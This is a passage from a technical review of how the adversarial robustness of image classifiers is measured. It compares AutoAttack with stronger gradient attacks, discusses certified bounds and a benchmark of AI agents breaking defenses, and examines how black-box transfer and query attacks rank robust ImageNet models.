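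At 8/255, this gave DiffPure a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data had 65.24% on the same images. Nie and colleagues used only 512 images because the evaluation required so much computation, so the sampling error on DiffPure's figure alone is about four points.

Two of their other results suggest that 70.64% may be too high. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy dropped to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They take this as a sign that randomness protects the model, but the same drop would appear if randomness mainly made the attack less effective. An older attack on purification defenses, which combines BPDA with averaging, left accuracy at 81.40%. Better gradients therefore lowered the figure by almost 11 points, and further improvements could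 lower it again.

Later papers addressed this weakness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined the existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier automatic attacks to memory demands, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, and introduced an attack designed to overcome these problems. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive evaluations of DiffPure insufficient. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a comprehensive evaluation found that the original work overestimated the gains from diffusion models. DiffPure's lead of about five points over adversarial training is therefore unreliable.

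Getting around the gradient problem with Square Attack would take a lot of computation. With 5,000 squares and 20 runs for each, an evaluator would have to run the denoising network about ten million times for a single image. A shorter attack would be feasible, but the En5RN result shows that high accuracy under such an attack can be weak evidence of robustness.

### Attackers limited to queries and attackers with the weights

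Resistance to Square Attack can be a real gain for a company that keeps its weights private. If noise or altered scores force an attacker to send ten times as many queries, some attackers will run out of budget or give up. Other defenses monitor the query history for long series of similar images, and an attack that needs more queries is easier for them to detect.

How much such a defense helps depends on the best attack a query-only attacker can use, which may not be the standard Square Attack. On the RegNet-Y, the first version of AAA appears to protect 79.9% of images, but it protects only 17.5% once the attacker reverses the search direction. A fair test of such a defense must therefore include averaged queries, reversed searches, decision-based attacks and transfer attacks.

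None of this is evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights. Adversarial training and AAA can both raise accuracy under Square Attack, but adversarial training removes many adversarial examples, while AAA only makes them harder to find by following the scores. On Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, adding AAA raised accuracy under Square Attack from 67.44% to 80.13% without changing the predicted labels. Because the labels stay the same, so does robust accuracy in the strict sense, and an evaluator should measure it with the score adjustment switched off.

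## How much lower stronger attacks push AutoAttack's figures

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower by breaking more of the same images. On adversarially trained networks of ordinary design, general-purpose attacks published since 2020 have typically lowered AutoAttack's figure by about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images out of 10,000. On defenses with unusual components, attacks adapted to the defense have lowered it by two percentage points in some cases and by fifty percentage points in one other.

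### General attacks that beat AutoAttack

In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) kept PGD with the margin loss but changed where it starts and which images it continues to attack.

Their starting points build on an earlier method, which gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then takes a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. Liu and colleagues ran this method on 11 defended networks and recorded which weights led to successful attacks. On some networks, the successful runs tended to start by lowering the score of the correct class, as expected, but on others they started by raising it, possibly because of gradient masking. Adaptive Auto Attack therefore uses its first round to find which weights work on the network it is attacking, and favours similar weights in later rounds.

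Before each new round, the attack also ranks the images by their margin and drops those furthest from being misclassified. It drops 10% more in each round, until only a few per cent are left. The dropped images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The starting point matters most on networks with misleading gradients. On Zhang and Xu's network, 150 steps per image left a robust accuracy of 42.52% when random weights set the starting point and 40.01% when learned weights did. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned weights, robust accuracy was 55.47%.

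Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks tested. The average difference was 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 0.46, on a network whose robust accuracy was 1.35% under AutoAttack. On Carmon's network, measured robust accuracy fell from 59.53% to 59.42%.

The new attack needed on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. Much of the saving in forward passes comes from leaving out Square Attack. On a network with a robust accuracy of 65.88%, AutoAttack made 51.2 million forward passes, about 33 million of which were Square Attack's 5,000 queries on each of the 6,588 surviving images.

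Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss instead. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) raises

L = p_max − p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max that of the most probable wrong class. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.3, and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. The gradient then gives the correct class's logit a weight of −0.42, the leading wrong class's logit 0.39, and all the others together 0.03. Once the top two classes are level at 0.45 each, the weights are −0.45, 0.45 and 0. The attack therefore takes all classes into account at first and concentrates on the top two as it nears the boundary between them.

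The first 25 of PMA's 100 steps change only one of the two probabilities, and the rest work on the difference between them. On a Swin-B network, PMA took 12 minutes to attack 10,000 images, while AutoAttack took 6.2 hours. Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with targeted APGD into an attack they call PMA+, and ran a much larger ensemble of 17 gradient attacks.

| Attack | Networks tested | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Computation compared with AutoAttack |
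| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 47 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.02 to 0.46 points lower | a tenth of the forward passes, under a fifth of the backward passes |
| PMA | 29 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | from 0.03 points lower to 0.37 higher | 3% of the running time |
| PMA+ | the same 29 | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower | 25% of the running time |
| 17 gradient attacks | 10 on CIFAR-10 | 0.07 to 0.99 points lower | not reported |

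Some of these gains are barely larger than the difference between two runs of AutoAttack. On RaWideResNet-70-16, Xie and colleagues measured 71.10% robust accuracy with AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 71.07%, and PMA+ gave 71.05%.

The 0.99-point drop was for a classifier that mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its robust accuracy was 68.06% under AutoAttack and 67.07% under all 17 attacks, which moved it from third to fifth among the ten networks. The other nine kept their order. The last eight attacks in the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.05 points on those nine but by 0.30 on the mixed classifier, so more attacks might well lower its figure further.

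On the networks tested so far, Adaptive Auto Attack and PMA+ both seem to meet RobustBench's condition for replacing AutoAttack, since they consistently lower robust accuracy further with less computation. But neither includes a gradient-free attack, so evaluators who switched to either would lose the warning that Square Attack provides.

PMA also has a weakness that doesn't show up on these 29 networks. Like the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of its loss rounds to zero when a network's logits are very large. AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids this problem. PMA alone is therefore a good quick test for adversarially trained networks, but it is risky to rely on for an unfamiliar defense.

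The choice of images can matter far more than the choice between these attacks. Xie and colleagues attacked five robust ImageNet models on a million photographs from the web. The photographs had no class labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. The share of predictions that PMA failed to change fell from over 59% on ImageNet's own images to under 19% on the web photographs. Many of the web photographs may not show any of ImageNet's thousand classes, which could make the predictions easier to change. On a sample of 10,000 web photographs, AutoAttack and PMA differed by less than one percentage point on every model.

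### How close single attacks come to the best known result

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks. It limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and measured robust accuracy over the whole range of perturbation bounds instead of at one bound.

Their measure of an attack's strength, called optimality, uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the bound. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The reference is a combined attack that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. Optimality is then

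(box − area of the attack) / (box − area of the combined attack),

where the box is clean accuracy multiplied by the bound at which the combined attack reduces robust accuracy to zero. If clean accuracy is 90% and that bound is 20/255, the box is 0.9 × 20 = 18, in units of 1/255. With an area of 8 for the combined attack and 8.2 for the attack under test, optimality is 9.8/10, or 98%.

Targeted APGD ranked first for l-infinity perturbations on both datasets, with an average optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, but it still missed some of the smaller perturbations that other attacks found. These results support both AutoAttack's choice of targeted APGD and its use of several attacks. They don't show how the complete AutoAttack would score, because Cinà and colleagues tested only gradient attacks and ran each one separately. Optimality is also measured against the best result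 from the attacks they tested, so an attack that scored 100% could still miss adversarial examples.

Differences between implementations were much larger than differences between the leading attacks. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in the ART library. ART's default of five restarts instead of one probably explains much of this gap, because the restarts use up the limited number of passes. On ImageNet, APGD reached 39.1% in the original code, which used cross-entropy, and 97% in the AdvLib library, which used DLR by default.

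Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unverified implementations and unequal computational budgets can produce misleading claims of robustness. For a researcher testing an ordinary adversarially trained network, a faulty or badly configured copy of APGD is probably a greater danger than missing the last 0.1 points that a newer attack would find.

### Certified bounds as a check

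A stronger attack can show that AutoAttack's figure is too high, but it takes a proof to limit how far the figure could fall. For the certified MNIST network in the 2020 evaluation, the proven robust accuracy was 93.32% and AutoAttack's figure was 93.96%, so a stronger attack could break at most 64 more of the 10,000 images.

Croce and Hein note that the network's own paper reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack's result and the certificate together show that this figure was between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high, so AutoAttack removed at least 79% of the error.

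Certificates can also expose faulty attacks. An attack that gave this network a robust accuracy of 92% would have to contain a bug, such as producing perturbations that exceed the permitted size.

The gap between certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is wider for the leading CIFAR-10 networks. According to Croce and Hein, provable defenses in 2020 could not yet compete with adversarial training at large perturbation bounds. If an adversarially trained network has no useful certificate, the best evidence that its measured robust accuracy is close to the true value is that very different attacks give nearly the same result. On RaWideResNet-70-16, Square Attack did not lower robust accuracy any further than AutoAttack's gradient attacks had, and Xie and colleagues' 17 gradient attacks lowered it only to 71.00%.

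That agreement makes a large error unlikely, but these searches could all miss the same adversarial examples. The exact calculation that revealed PGD's ten-point error on a small MNIST network is not yet feasible for a network of this size.

### A defense that AutoAttack overestimated by fifty points

The robust accuracy of the defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 11.3% under an adapted attack. The defense classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than that of any CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests at the same bound.

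Zhang and colleagues explain why this defense looked more credible than earlier ones. Its AutoAttack figure was high but plausible. When an attack could make large changes to an image, those changes looked meaningful to people, as they tend to on robust models. This suggested that the attack was following useful gradients and that the network relied on the same kinds of features as people do.

An attack can make good progress over large distances and still fail within 8/255 of the original image. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by averaging gradients and bypassing the part of the ensemble that masked the gradients. Standard AutoAttack does neither. Its APGD attacks compute one gradient per step, and they halve the step size based on how often the loss has risen, which is partly due to chance when the model is noisy. The noise also misleads Square Attack.

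AutoAttack's rand version averages gradients, but it still computes them through the part of the model that masks them. To replace that part, someone has to read the code and find the operation responsible, so no general setting for step sizes or restarts can replace this work.

Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier randomised defense, as a precedent. Attacks on ME-Net also produced perturbations that people could interpret, yet it had little robustness against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020, including ME-Net and the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack's figure for the k-winners-take-all network was far below the original claim but still about ten percentage points above what longer runs of Square Attack found. AutoAttack can therefore show that a defense is weak and still overestimate its robust accuracy.

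Such errors also occur in deterministic networks. An adapted attack lowered the measured robust accuracy of the MeanSparse networks on RobustBench, which are deterministic, by two to three points, at least twenty times the typical reduction from a better general attack.

### Testing whether an attack is strong enough

An evaluator can check for this kind of failure before trusting the result. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a modified version of the defended model in which adversarial examples are known to exist. If the attack can't find them there, its failure on the real defense is little evidence of robustness. An attack that passes the test may still miss adversarial examples in the real defense, because they may be harder to find.

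The proposed test works for models whose last layer is linear, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the network's features. Models with other designs need their own version of the test. Adapting the test takes some work, but much less than designing a successful attack. The test can show that the evaluator needs a better attack.

Sometimes AutoAttack doesn't produce a usable figure. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, studied whether image classifiers that process images more like people do are also more robust. They wanted to include seven VOne models, which imitate the first stage of visual processing in the brain. Earlier work had found that imitating this stage made networks more robust to white-box attacks.

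Hoak and colleagues dropped all seven models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the models' robustness. That is plausible, but the failed runs don't confirm it, and the researchers did not try an adaptive attack. Leaving the models out was still safer than publishing a high figure from an unsuitable test. However, their results for the remaining 118 models don't cover one of the best-known attempts to make networks robust by copying the brain.

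### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how well language models can break published defenses on their own, as a security researcher would. It also includes simpler defenses that resemble homework exercises.

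| System | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent designed for the benchmark | 75% | 13% |
| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The agent did better on the exercises than on the real defenses, so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of attacking real code. The results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then. The results show that some automation was already possible, but not how many defenses a current agent could break.

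Even a modest success rate is useful because adversarial examples are easy to check. A script can confirm that each image stays within the permitted bound and that the unmodified defense misclassifies it, no matter how the agent found it. An agent that breaks one defense in five saves an expert the work of breaking that one, and its adversarial examples can immediately lower that defense's robust accuracy on a leaderboard.

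A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. An agent that breaks 21% of real defenses fails on the other 79%, which may include some that a person could break. A developer could also keep changing a defense until a particular agent fails, just as they could with AutoAttack.

Agents would also make results harder to compare. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, while an agent might find an effective attack on one defense but miss one on the next, or do better with a newer language model. A leaderboard could keep AutoAttack as the common test and use agents to search for lower figures, as RobustBench already does with adaptive attacks from outside researchers. Agents would help most with unusual defenses, where expert time is scarce and the fixed test is least reliable.

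## Whether AutoAttack's ranking of models holds for black-box attackers

Djilani and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether the models that look most robust under AutoAttack are also the most robust against attackers who lack the models' weights. The models ranked in broadly the same order in both cases, but the differences among the best models almost disappeared against black-box attackers, and one highly ranked model was unusually vulnerable to perturbations generated on undefended networks.

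### Nine models and fourteen attacks

Djilani and colleagues attacked nine models from RobustBench on the same 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, with a bound of 4/255. Three are ResNets with ordinary adversarial training. Four are large ConvNeXt and Swin networks whose adversarial training also used pretraining and extensive data augmentation. The other two are ViT-S, a small vision transformer that begins with convolutional layers, and an ensemble that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one.

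Ten of the fourteen attacks are transfer attacks. MI-FGSM, for example, takes ten gradient steps with momentum on a surrogate model. Two others, Square Attack and SignFlip, use only queries, up to 1,000 per image. SignFlip uses only the predicted label from each query.

The other two, BASES and TREMBA, are hybrids. BASES runs PGD on a weighted combination of ten surrogates, submits the result to the target, adjusts the weights based on the response, and repeats this for 20 rounds. It needs few queries because it searches over ten weights instead of about 150,000 pixel values, but it can only find perturbations that some mixture of its surrogates would produce. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation, then searches for a good list by querying the target about 4,000 times per image.

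The success rates can't be shares of all 5,000 images. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 34.96% for the ResNet-50, which would make AutoAttack's success rate 65.04%, but Djilani and colleagues report 43.84%. If they counted only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, its clean accuracy would be about 62%, which is plausible. The same calculation gives about 51% for the ResNet-18 and 80% for Swin-L.

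Square Attack's 79.04% success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 almost certainly applies to a bound of 4/255, because the 16.06% reported alongside it for the adversarially trained network matches the result reported for that network at 4/255.

### Where the rankings agree

The table lists the models in RobustBench's order, with the success rates of AutoAttack and four black-box attacks against each. BASES and TREMBA used undefended surrogates. A dash marks results that Djilani and colleagues show only in a chart.

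| Model | Robust accuracy on RobustBench | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |
| ConvNeXt V2 and Swin-L ensemble | 58.50% | 25.48% | – | – | 2.94% | 4.77% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 1.14% | 0.96% |
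| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| ViT-S with convolutions | 48.08% | 34.76% | – | – | 1.54% | 1.55% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.32% | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% |

The seven models with exact figures for both attacks rank in the same order by success rate under AutoAttack and Square Attack. Square Attack's success rate is between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's on each model. This is good evidence that a large gap between models under AutoAttack also appears under query attacks. For example, both attacks succeed about twice as often on the ResNet-18 as on Swin-L.

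The order of the four large networks under Square Attack means little, because their success rates differ by only 0.34 points, or fewer than 20 images. AutoAttack separates the same networks by about two points. Square Attack finds a third as many adversarial examples, so the gap would shrink to about 0.7 points even if the ranking carried over perfectly. Separating these models would require a stronger black-box attack or far more images.

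Transfer attacks from undefended surrogates are even less informative at 4/255. Eleven of the fourteen black-box attacks succeed more often on the ResNet-50 than on the ResNet-18, although the ResNet-50 is clearly more robust under AutoAttack. But these attacks break very few images. MI-FGSM succeeds on 1.28% of the ResNet-18's correctly labelled images and 1.68% of the ResNet-50's, or roughly 30 and 50 images. At 8/255, where success rates are higher, none of the eleven succeeds more often on the ResNet-50 than on the ResNet-18.

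The ranking is clearer at larger perturbations. At 16/255, TREMBA succeeds on 37.39% of images against the ResNet-18 and 16.41% against Swin-L. If the ensemble is excluded, TREMBA's results follow RobustBench's order apart from a near tie between ConvNeXt-L (17.21%) and Swin-B (17.17%). The ensemble ranks second on RobustBench but fifth against TREMBA, which succeeds on 21.84% of images.

### Why the ensemble does worse

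AutoAttack succeeds slightly less often against the ensemble than against any other model, but BASES succeeds almost four times as often against the ensemble as against Swin-L. Even compared with the ResNet-18, the ensemble is more vulnerable at 4/255 to nine of the twelve black-box attacks with exact figures for both models.

At 16/255, however, all twelve attacks succeed more often on the ResNet-18 than on the ensemble. Success rates also leave out images that a model gets wrong without an attack, and the ResNet-18 has far more of these. Under BASES at 4/255, the ensemble still labels roughly three quarters of all images correctly, compared with about half for the ResNet-18. The ensemble's weakness therefore matters mainly in comparison with the other leading models.

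Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's ordinary network makes it vulnerable to black-box attacks. These attacks usually build their perturbations on ordinary surrogates, and the perturbations tend to fool other ordinary networks. A perturbation that changes the ordinary network's scores enough can change the ensemble's answer even when the adversarially trained network is still correct. A white-box attack has to work against the whole mixture, and AutoAttack may not fully exploit the ordinary network's weakness. The mixed CIFAR-10 classifier on which Xie and colleagues' 17 gradient attacks beat AutoAttack by almost a point may be a similar case.

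If the explanation is right, the ensemble should lose its disadvantage when the attacker switches to a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues ran that experiment to study surrogates, and their results are consistent with this prediction. With robust surrogates, eight of eleven attacks succeed less often against the ensemble than against either Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L. For example, MI-FGSM succeeds on 7.59% of images against the ensemble and 8.94% against Swin-L, compared with 2.00% and 0.51% when it uses an ordinary surrogate.

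One of the three exceptions also supports the explanation. LGV trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of the weights during this training. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of these versions, all derived from a robust network, and found that they had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. LGV's surrogates are therefore effectively undefended, and the attack still succeeds more often on the ensemble (4.90%) than on Swin-L (1.57%). An attack on the ensemble's ordinary network alone would be a more direct test, but Djilani and colleagues don't report one.

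### What changes with a robust surrogate

Switching surrogates changes the results far more than extra computation does. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, quadrupling the computation left the success rate at 2.56% for BASES and 5.24% for TREMBA. Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with robust ones. MI-FGSM and GHOST used a single WideResNet-101-2, either ordinary or adversarially trained. GHOST randomly rescales parts of its surrogate at each step, so the gradients come from slightly different networks. For BASES and TREMBA, the robust surrogates also included a Swin-B. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones.

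| Target | MI-FGSM | GHOST | TREMBA | BASES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.62% → 15.96% | 49.36% → 17.95% | 89.56% → 67.54% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98% → 12.44% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 4.06% → 10.58% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 1.47% → 4.94% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| Ensemble | 2.00% → 7.59% | 1.70% → 6.69% | 2.94% → 5.33% | 4.77% → 11.77% |
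| Swin-L | 0.51% → 8.94% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.25% → 4.40% | 1.26% → 12.55% |

Robust surrogates work much better than ordinary ones against robust targets, but much worse against an undefended target. To see why, Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. A step that raises the loss on a robust surrogate is therefore more likely than a step computed on an ordinary one to raise the loss on a robust target.

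The choice of surrogate can also change which attack is strongest. When surrogate-based attacks use ordinary surrogates, Square Attack is by far the most successful black-box attack on Swin-L, with a success rate of 8.65%. With robust surrogates, BASES reaches 12.55%, and MI-FGSM reaches 8.94% without querying the target. On the ResNet-18, however, Square Attack reaches 20.58%, while the best attack with a robust surrogate reaches 14.40%. An evaluation that runs only Square Attack, or only transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates, can therefore miss the strongest attack on a particular model.

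The Swin-B surrogate probably helped BASES somewhat against the large models, because Swin-B comes from the same research group as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L and uses the same kind of training. That help can't explain the whole gain, since BASES improved almost as much on the ResNet-18, and the single-surrogate attacks improved without Swin-B.

AutoAttack succeeds twice as often on the ResNet-18 as on the other three robust targets, but BASES with robust surrogates succeeds at nearly the same rate on all four, between 11.77% and 12.55%. The ResNet-18 still has much lower robust accuracy under BASES, labeling about 45% of all images correctly compared with about 70% for Swin-L. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in their clean accuracy.

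Djilani and colleagues don't report how many images an attacker could break by running BASES and Square Attack one after the other. For Swin-L, the combined success rate must lie between 12.55%, if Square Attack breaks only images that BASES also breaks, and 21.20%, if the two attacks break entirely different images. Even the upper limit is below AutoAttack's 25.98%.

Comparing attacks by queries alone favours those that do most of their computation on the attacker's own computer. BASES queries the target far less often than Square Attack but runs PGD on its surrogates in every round, and TREMBA has to train a generator first. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a review of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, argues that assessments should take this local running time into account, and finds that some attacks can reach notably higher success rates when assessments do so. It also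 calls for tests in more varied and harder settings, which would include robust targets.

### How the results compare with BlackboxBench

The much larger comparison in *BlackboxBench* also suggests that surrogates are a major source of attack strength. Among attacks that use the target's scores, MCG was the best, PRGF was close behind, and Square Attack was the best random search. MCG and PRGF both use surrogate models to decide what to try on the target. CISA, the strongest attack that sees only labels, uses a surrogate too. Zheng and colleagues found that surrogate-assisted score attacks kept high success rates even with very small perturbations.

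These rankings come from attacks on a ResNet-50 that apparently had no defense, so the same methods may not lead on robust models. With ordinary surrogates, for example, TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images on an undefended ResNet-50 but only 3.56% on an adversarially trained one. Still, Djilani and colleagues did not test MCG, PRGF, CISA or SIA, which was the strongest untargeted transfer attack in BlackboxBench. An attacker who combined one of these with a robust surrogate might well exceed the 12.55% that BASES reached on Swin-L.

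Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. They also measured transfer between all 144 pairings of twelve models from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Similar architecture was an unreliable guide to transfer, since perturbations transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer. The similarity between the perturbations that fool each model was a better guide. An attacker choosing a surrogate model would therefore gain little from knowing only that a service uses a convolutional network, but a lot from knowing that the network is adversarially trained.

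BlackboxBench also shows that some models can be harder than others for black-box attackers but not for white-box attackers. When the surrogate was identical to the target, which made the attack effectively white-box, none of the twelve models resisted. But most query attacks needed more queries, relative to their success rate, against a small ConvNeXt and a ViT-B/16 than against a ResNet-50 or a VGG-19. AutoAttack can't rank such models, because it would leave all of them with a robust accuracy close to zero.

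Zheng and colleagues' plots suggest a reason for the difference. Around ordinary images, the regions that the ResNet-50 and the VGG-19 assign to each class are small and fragmented, so a random change is more likely to cross a boundary. The models that are harder to attack have larger, more continuous regions. Every kind of query attack also needs more queries when an image is far from a boundary. This may also be why the rankings agree on robust models, because adversarial training moves the boundaries away from the images and leaves fewer adversarial examples for any attacker to find.

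### Whether white-box robustness can stand in for black-box robustness

Djilani and colleagues conclude that their findings support AutoAttack as a benchmark for black-box robustness. The best argument for this view is that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones. If AutoAttack's figure for Swin-L is close to the true value, as the evidence on adversarially trained networks suggests, no black-box attack at 4/255 can fool the model on many more than 26% of the images it labels correctly. We can't say the same of a ResNet-18, because about half of its correctly labelled images have known adversarial examples.

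A model that ranks high under Square Attack can still rank low under AutoAttack. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers tested in 2020, Chan's network ranked first under Square Attack and next to last under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues were very unlikely to find a similar case, because they chose peer-reviewed models from RobustBench, whose entry rules exclude several kinds of defense that disrupt attacks.

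The seven models also provide less evidence that the rankings agree than their number might suggest. The three ResNets come from one research group and the four large networks from another. The large networks have more parameters, higher clean accuracy and more elaborate training, so the match in the overall order depends mostly on a single large difference between the ResNets and the large networks. The rankings also agree on the order of the ResNets, but the differences among the large networks under Square Attack are too small to interpret.

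*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison that included many other kinds of defense, offers some support for the view that new defenses rarely protect against black-box attackers alone. On each of two datasets, seven of the nine defenses tested improved accuracy by less than 25% against an adaptive black-box attacker. But the comparison predates most of the models on today's leaderboard and leaves out query-only attacks.

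AutoAttack's ranking is least useful for defenses that target the attacker's search, such as AAA. *Counter-Samples* describes another, which answers each query with the model's output for an altered version of the image, optimised to work against the attacker's goal. A white-box ranking of the underlying networks doesn't indicate how much either defense would slow an attacker.
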